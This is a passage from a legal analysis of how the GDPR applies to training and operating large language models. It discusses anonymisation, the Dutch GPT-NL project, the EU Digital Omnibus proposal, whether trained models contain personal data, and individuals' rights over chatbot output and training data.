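Moerel and Storm argue that for a language model, whether a person is a public figure matters more than the authorities' distinction between special-category and ordinary data. In her later IAPP article on training data, Moerel gives the example of someone asking a chatbot whether King Charles has cancer. The answer is health data, but the public has an obvious interest in the health of a head of state.

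The example of the King's diagnosis is less difficult than Moerel suggests. Buckingham Palace announced it in February 2024, so the King has arguably made it public within the meaning of Article 9. Her question about whether Michael Jackson was convicted of a crime falls outside the GDPR, which doesn't protect the dead. Her argument has more force in the hard case, where a newspaper reveals a living politician's illness or affair.

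Moerel uses John Smith as an example of a non-public person. Many people have that name and the web contains little about each, so a model is likely to make mistakes about them. Moerel and Storm doubt that a provider has any legitimate interest in including non-public people in a model's answers, and they report that chatbot providers seem to have stopped doing so. The accuracy argument is weaker for a private person with a rare name, because a model might give specific and correct information about them. However, Moerel wants providers to anonymise the data of all non-public people before training, which would cover that person too.

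Even for public figures, Moerel and Storm would filter out passport details, credit card numbers and precise locations, and they would have providers use reputable sources instead of gossip sites. In a more recent IAPP article on the Digital Omnibus, Moerel adds that publicly accessible information is not necessarily in the public domain. People share things on social media with a particular audience in mind, and others publish private details to harm someone. She draws on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it.

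The GDPR does not define a public person. Courts weigh someone's role in public life case by case when they decide on requests to remove search results, but a provider needs a rule that software can apply to billions of pages. Any such rule will misclassify some local politicians, crime victims and people who were briefly in the news.

### Contextual anonymisation

Deleting every name from the training data would harm a model's ability to understand ordinary sentences, as well as its knowledge of famous people. Moerel describes a sentence in which James inspects a car and finds that it is time for an oil change. A human reader knows that the car, not James, needs the oil. A model has to learn this from many sentences about people and objects, which it cannot do if the people are missing.

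Moerel proposes contextual anonymisation, in which the provider hides who a text is about but keeps the relationships within it. For example, the provider might replace James with another name throughout a document, so that the text still shows who did what. Moerel says these techniques are still developing. Details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, are easier to remove, because software can recognise them and the sentence makes sense without them.

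Names are only part of what identifies people. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents* (2025) uses the term quasi-identifiers for details such as nationality, occupation and workplace, which may identify a person in combination but not alone. It therefore considers testing anonymised text by trying to recover the person's identity from it. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) also rejects the assumption that removing the identifiers software detects is enough to protect privacy. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, points out that whether a detail is private can depend on facts outside the text. A phone number may belong to a public body or a private individual, and a description of someone may come from a short story or a harassment campaign.

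How well anonymisation and filtering protect people is an empirical question, and Moerel offers no measurements.

### GPT-NL

Moerel's main example of good practice is GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the IT cooperative SURF are developing it with a public budget of €13.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). Work began in 2023 and training in June 2025, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). A March 2026 presentation by GPT-NL (2026) gives the model's size as 26 billion parameters.

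*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the training data that the project has published. This part contains about 36 billion Dutch tokens (words or pieces of words). Municipal council documents supply 14 billion of them, and much of the rest comes from government publications, court rulings, parliament and archives. The corpus also has 207 billion English tokens, 48 billion in other languages, mainly German, and 232 billion of computer code. Dutch news publishers and other partners supplied roughly 25 billion more Dutch tokens, which the project does not release.

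Moerel writes that GPT-NL uses "opt-in datasets" and no scraped data, which is a slight oversimplification. The corpus includes 37 million words from a general web crawl, though only from sites whose open licences the team had verified, and 6.2 billion tokens of machine-translated, openly licensed YouTube transcripts. More importantly, any opting in was done by the copyright holders, not by the people mentioned in the texts. A newspaper that licenses its archive cannot consent on behalf of everyone it has written about, so GPT-NL still needs a legal basis for using those people's data.

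According to Moerel, the project counts someone as a public person only if they have a Wikipedia page, and then uses only information about their public role. Van Oort and colleagues document the Wikipedia test for one source, the fact database Wikidata, where they removed entries on people without a page. The test is easy to automate, but it lets Wikipedia's volunteers decide who counts as public, and they also write about people known for a single event.

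The team also used software to replace personal information across the corpus, then checked 100 documents by hand. They found some unnecessary replacements and no missed personal information, but warn that the sample was small. If the sample was random, then at 95% confidence, as many as 3% of documents could still contain personal information the software missed.

According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), an article based on the team's own account, the Dutch data protection authority has used GPT-NL as an example of what the GDPR permits, and its French counterpart, the CNIL, adapted its guidance in light of the project's experience. The team also published its data protection impact assessment, and claims that the model complies fully with the GDPR and the AI Act.

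GPT-NL shows that a provider can build a language model without indiscriminate scraping, which weakens the argument that a strict reading of the GDPR would ban such models. But its developers designed it to summarise, simplify and answer questions from documents, not to store general knowledge, and they do not present it as a competitor to the largest models. It also keeps information about public figures, some of which is bound to be sensitive, so the developers would probably also have to rely on something like Moerel and Storm's reading of Article 9.

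The project released a beta version to selected partners in February 2026. One of them, the Dutch national library, planned to test it until mid-November, and the project expected to launch a public version at the end of the year, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026). In November, TNO described a newsroom trial at the publisher DPG Media.

Moerel's own role in GPT-NL is unclear. Van Oort and colleagues thank Morrison Foerster for legal guidance but do not name her. According to the programme for IAPP's *Tricks of the Trade* (2025), she spoke about training models under the GDPR on 19 November 2025 with GPT-NL's product manager and the head of the CNIL's AI department. Her article praising the model lists only her Tilburg post, not her firm's work for the project. Readers should know about that work when they weigh her praise.

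### The Digital Omnibus and the opt-out

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a rule on AI training to the GDPR. Under a new Article 88c, providers could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI if they applied enhanced safeguards and gave people an unconditional right to opt out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission presents the whole package as a way to cut compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029. Moerel thinks disagreement among the authorities probably prompted the AI provisions.

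Moerel accepts the opt-out where a company trains on its own users' data, because the company knows who they are and can give them an objection form. In May 2025 the Irish authority let Meta go ahead on this basis after Meta agreed to clearer notices, a simpler objection form, filters and other safeguards. The British authority took the same approach to LinkedIn in September. She concludes that Article 88c would only confirm existing practice here and "seems unnecessary". That is a little strong, since she also reports that the Dutch authority had serious concerns about LinkedIn's plans and had not settled whether they were lawful.

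Moerel argues that the opt-out makes no sense for scraped data. A provider has no relationship with the people on the pages it copies, so it would need a register open to everyone in the world. The EDPB and the CNIL had earlier suggested similar registers, in which people could list websites that providers should not scrape for their data, but the CNIL dropped the idea from its updated guidance. An unconditional opt-out also goes beyond the GDPR's right to object, which a controller can sometimes override. Her main objection is that a register protects only those who sign up, and she asks whether everything would be allowed if her 80-year-old grandmother forgot to opt out.

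Article 88c would require enhanced safeguards for everyone, including the grandmother, so an opt-out does harm only if providers or regulators treat it as a substitute for filtering. The practical objection is stronger. To honour a request from one John Smith, a provider would have to work out which pages are about him and not his namesakes. It would therefore need more information about him, which is what he wants to avoid.

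### The exemption for residual data

The Commission would also add Article 9(2)(k), an exemption for "residual" special-category data. A provider would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the provider would have to prevent the data from appearing in the model's outputs or otherwise reaching third parties.

Moerel objects that the exemption for residual personal data doesn't fit public persons. Providers deliberately leave in facts such as the Pope being Catholic, because they want the model to be able to state them. Such data are not residual, and a provider that let the model repeat them would breach the exemption's conditions. She asks the Commission to rethink the exemption.

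If a scraper accidentally copied a page about a private person's illness, the exemption would still give the provider an answer to Korff's point that collection alone breaches Article 9. For public persons, though, it could leave providers worse off than Moerel suggests, because a court might infer from a narrow exemption for accidental data that lawmakers did not mean to allow deliberate use. That would weaken her argument from *GC and Others*.

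### The proposal at the end of 2026

The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that they kept the Commission's proposal to name legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI, now in Article 88 bis. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council will then negotiate with the Commission's help, and any part of the text may still change.

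Privacy campaigners oppose the plan for nearly the opposite reasons to Moerel's. Schrems warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). His organisation, noyb, condemned the member states' position as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in *AI* (2026). Moerel does not object to legitimate interest as the basis for training.

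## Individual rights and responsibility after training

If personal data remain in a language model after training, people may have rights against the model itself. If not, people can only object to its output.

### The Hamburg authority's view

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the position that a trained language model contains no personal data. The reasoning in its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* starts with tokens, the pieces into which software splits text before training. The software splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and turns each token into a number. The model then learns how likely the tokens are to appear together. In some contexts "ller" is most likely to follow "Mü", while in others it is "he", which forms "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority concluded that the model holds these probabilities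 but not the name.

The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each relates to a particular person or their property. According to the authority, fragments like "ller" and the mathematical relations between them do not relate to a particular person. Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

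HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training data from models. But the Court counts information as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority thought extraction took too much expertise, time and money, and might be illegal under German law.

This view means that people cannot ask to see, correct or delete anything in the model, only in the input and output of the system around it, such as a chatbot. It also means that a company does not break the law merely by using a model that was trained unlawfully by its developer.

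The argument from tokens is weak. Every computer file breaks text into units that mean nothing alone, and a file of names is still personal data. *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, points out that a model records, in a complex form, that the fragments of "Adrian Lobsiger" belong together. A model also predicts each token from all the text before it, so if a question about the head of the Swiss data protection authority reliably produces Lobsiger's name, the model has learned a fact about him as well as a spelling pattern. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on how hard it is to extract the data.

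### Memorisation and the EDPB's test

Researchers extracted identifiable data from ChatGPT with a budget of only $200, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. HmbBfDI replied that this covered only the cost of 25 million queries, and not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of data. That is a fair point about systematic extraction, but finding out about one person can be much easier. Pesch (2025), a law professor at Erlangen, wrote *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* in response to a consultation on memorised data by Germany's federal data protection authority. It notes that chatbot users can extract training data with a prompt as simple as "Who is...". It adds that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from every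 relevant pre-trained model, though nobody knows how much more they could extract.

Nolte and colleagues report that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. A model is therefore much more likely to have memorised information about a politician whose biography appears on thousands of pages than about someone mentioned on a single page. A model can also make statements about a real person that it has not memorised. *The AI Filing Cabinet That Isn’t There*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, distinguishes memorisation from hallucination, where the model makes something up, and from inference. The paper is right that a model is not a searchable database, but the GDPR does not require a searchable database in order to apply.

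The Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a trained model ever counts as personal data. The EDPB answered on 17 December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which requires authorities to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract those data from the model, and that a query could produce them, intentionally or not. The assessment must cover every means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

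This test is demanding because a model has to meet it for each person in the training data. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) gives the example of a public figure whose data could prevent the entire model from being anonymous. On that reading, a model that has learned who the king of the Netherlands is would probably fail. In *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) argues that the EDPB had to reject the claim that storing a model never involves processing personal data.

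A Munich court reached a similar result in a November 2025 copyright case, holding that a model contained song lyrics. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, that view also affects data protection, including who must ensure that a third party's model complies with the GDPR.

Hamburg's data protection authority seems to have changed its position. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that it expressly gave up its earlier view at the Cologne hearing on Meta. Days after the judgment, the authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models. That statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing of the individual remains in a model after training, though it is not quite a retraction, since data can influence a model without remaining readable in it.

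### Moerel and Storm's reply to Hamburg

Moerel and Storm responded in October 2024 with an article, saying in its title that whether models "store" personal data is the wrong question. According to Morrison Foerster, the article examined both of Hamburg's consequences. In her next IAPP article, Moerel repeats its point that a model generates probable answers rather than looking them up in a database, so removing an item from the training data may not change the answer.

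Hamburg's data protection authority describes the technology in much the same way, and both sides apply people's requests to the model's output. The dispute over storage therefore matters less than it first appears for someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating something about them. It matters more for companies that use a model somebody else trained.

### Using an unlawfully trained model

The EDPB did not accept Hamburg's second consequence as a general rule. If personal data remain in the model and the developer uses it, authorities must assess case by case whether the unlawful training affects that use. If another company uses the model, authorities should consider whether that company made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a breach. The unlawful training stops affecting the model's later operation only if the developer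 has truly anonymised the model.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) doubts that companies can carry out these checks. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, it calls the proof almost impossible in practice for large language models, because the training data usually come from the open internet and nobody can document them fully. Although its legal theory has weakened, the authority still focuses its supervision on the finished system around the model, and now concentrates on that system's safeguards.

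### Who answers for a chatbot's output

If people have rights over a chatbot's output, somebody has to answer their requests. In *Data subjects as controllers* (September 2024), Moerel and Storm read the Hamburg paper as placing this duty on whoever deploys the chatbot, not the model's provider. They asked what this would mean for a chatbot offered directly to consumers. The consumer might then be the controller for their own prompts and the answers. But the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so most consumers would have no duties under it to the people they ask about. The provider would have none either, leaving a person harmed by an answer with nobody to turn to.

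The Hamburg paper does not fully lead to this gap. HmbBfDI wrote that requests can concern the system of "the responsible provider or deployer", and a company that runs its own chatbot provides both a system and a model. The AI Act also does not treat consumers as deployers, because its definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The argument is more useful against companies whose terms of service make users responsible for what they type.

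The EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce had already rejected such terms in May 2024. It wrote that OpenAI must assume people will sooner or later enter personal data, because ChatGPT is open to the public. If those data become part of the model and reach another user, OpenAI remains responsible and cannot argue that it had prohibited the input. The Taskforce relied on the GDPR's fairness principle, under which a company may not transfer its risks to the people whose data it uses. Moerel and Storm apply the same principle to a chatbot's answers.

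Moerel and Storm compare the problem to early social networks, which argued that users published the data and were therefore responsible for it. In 2009 the EDPB's predecessor decided that the networks were controllers and that users were not, as long as they stayed within the household exemption. Users could lose the exemption by acting for a company, by pursuing commercial, political or charitable aims, or by opening their profile to every member. Moerel and Storm think chatbot users deserve the same protection, since they have no meaningful influence on the chatbot beyond choosing to use it.

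This last point supports their conclusion better than fairness does, because influence over the processing makes someone a controller, while the fairness principle governs how a controller must behave. But the point does not excuse every user. Someone who asks a chatbot for damaging facts about a neighbour and posts the answer online has chosen their own purpose. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused the household exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page.

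Pesch suggests that providers and users may sometimes be jointly responsible. Providers shape the output through the system's design and the choice of training data, and users can often see little of either. Under the GDPR, people can exercise their rights against any joint controller, so the neighbour could then go to the provider even if the user ignored the request.

### Rights over training data

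Writing alone for the IAPP in January 2025, Moerel argued that it is contradictory for authorities to want providers to anonymise training data as far as possible and also to answer individuals' requests about it. The better a provider anonymises the data, the less it can find about any one person. Article 11 of the GDPR allows for this, since a controller need not keep extra information just to identify people who might make a request.

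Regulators have suggested ways around the problem. The CNIL proposed that people send the provider an exact copy of the content that concerns them, so it can search for a match. Moerel replies that a document is unlikely to keep its original form once the provider has processed it, so the provider may have used the content even if the search finds nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended traceable records of the personal data used. Moerel objects that such records would help providers re-identify people and so undo the anonymisation.

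She also thinks that successful requests would achieve little. Deleting a sentence from the training data does not change a model already trained on it, and a new model may still give the same answer. She wants providers to deal with requests by blocking harmful answers, and worries that pointless requests about training data will crowd out the useful ones. She thinks public figures need no rights over training data, because they can go to whoever published the information.

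The city of Hamburg already uses a version of this approach in LLMoin, a text assistant for its civil servants. The system identifies what the user is requesting and checks it against a denylist, so the city can act on objections, corrections and deletions without changing the model. HmbBfDI finished its review in October 2025 and found the safeguards sufficient, partly because only a limited group of staff uses the system, so it would be harder to show that they are sufficient for a public chatbot.

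Blocking has weaknesses that Moerel does not address. Desfontaines argues that filters cannot stop every leak because there is no way to define whether an answer contains personal data or whether a user's question is appropriate. Filters are also part of the chatbot, not the model, so when a provider releases a model for download, as Meta has done with Llama, anyone can run it without them. A denylist is also a list of people who want to be left alone, similar to the opt-out registers that Moerel rejects partly because people have to sign up.

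Moerel's advice that public figures go to the publisher also does not help when the publisher has already deleted the page. Pesch warns that language models can undermine the right to be forgotten, because a model trained on a page may still reveal its content after someone has persuaded the website to delete it.

Moerel judges rights over training data mainly by whether they change a model's answers. But the right of access is also meant to let people check whether a controller is acting lawfully. A provider that says it has removed private people's data may have missed some, and an access request that turned up a home address would reveal this even if the model never repeated the address. For text, though, such requests would work less often if Moerel's doubts about searching the data are correct.

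### Whether a model can forget

Much of Moerel's case depends on her claim that machine unlearning, or making a trained model forget something, is not yet possible. She points to a competition Google launched in 2023 to find a method, and says the only option for now is to retrain the entire model. This generally takes several months for a sophisticated model.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) agreed with Moerel in May 2025, telling Facebook and Instagram users that an objection would keep their data out of future training, but that current technology could not remove the influence of data already used. Pesch disagreed three months later, writing that removal is usually laborious but not impossible, whatever providers claim. The EDPB also lists unlearning among the measures a provider might take, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

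The disagreement is partly about what counts as forgetting. Retraining a model without someone's data removes their influence completely, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce a particular passage, but they don't guarantee that every trace is gone. Moerel's claim is too absolute if it covers these methods, but she is right that a provider cannot delete a person's data from a model as it would from a customer database.

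Unlearning can also harm other people. Pesch notes that removing some personal data may make the remaining data easier to extract, and accepts that a filter may sometimes be enough to protect the person's interests. This supports Moerel's preference for blocking, though her reason is different.

### An example: a false statement about a private person

Suppose a teacher who is not a public figure asks a chatbot about herself, and it falsely states that her school dismissed her for theft. She first needs to know where the statement came from. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* distinguishes between details that the chatbot took from the prompt, from an internet search and from the model itself. If the statement came from a web page, she can contact the publisher. Otherwise, she can direct her request at three levels.

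If a model generates a claim that a woman committed theft, she can ask the provider what its training data contains about her and have errors corrected or deleted. The provider may reply that it cannot tell her apart from others with the same name. If the model fabricated the claim, the training data contains nothing to correct. If the claim came from a web page, deleting the provider's copy might help with the next model but would not change the current one.

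Under the Hamburg data protection authority's 2024 view, a woman has no data protection rights over a model that falsely links her to a theft. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, she may have some if the model contains her personal data, but the invented theft is difficult to locate in it. Unlearning could at best make the model less likely to repeat the claim, and retraining it for her alone is unrealistic.

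The chatbot's output names her and is false, so it conflicts with the GDPR's accuracy principle, as *Data Protection and Large Language Models* explains for invented answers generally. Hamburg's data protection authority and Moerel would both let her make a request about the output. She should start with the company or public body whose chatbot she used, or with the developer if it offers the chatbot to the public itself. The developer can then block answers about her.

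Blocking suits the teacher, who probably does not want a chatbot to discuss her, but it suits public figures less well. One of the complaints that prompted VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* (2024) came from Schrems's organisation noyb, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. According to Bloomberg Tax, however, the Taskforce wrote that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR.

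The teacher also had to discover the statement before she could object, and a prospective employer might have read it first. A right to have answers blocked on request therefore does not meet Moerel's standard of material protection. Moerel also recommends that chatbots not give out personal data about private individuals, and this general safeguard is the better protection.

### What the AI Office can ask

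The teacher cannot check whether that safeguard works or whether the provider filtered its training data properly. In the IAPP article, Moerel leaves such checks to regulators, including the AI Office, which can ask for a provider's "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)".

The phrase comes from Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists what providers of general-purpose models must put in their technical documentation. Article 53 requires providers to keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. A provider therefore has to describe its filtering even if nobody has complained, and the description could help a data protection authority decide what to investigate.

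The connection is looser than Moerel suggests. The AI Office enforces the AI Act and cannot decide that a provider has breached the GDPR. The documentation is confidential, so the teacher would not see it. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare it unless their model poses systemic risk, even though these are the models that others can run without the provider's filters.

A description of a filter also does not show how many names it misses. Moerel recommends that data protection authorities work with researchers to assess the filtering and anonymisation tools now in use and share the best practices. Pesch would go further by requiring providers to carry out their own studies and give the authorities evidence that their safeguards work.
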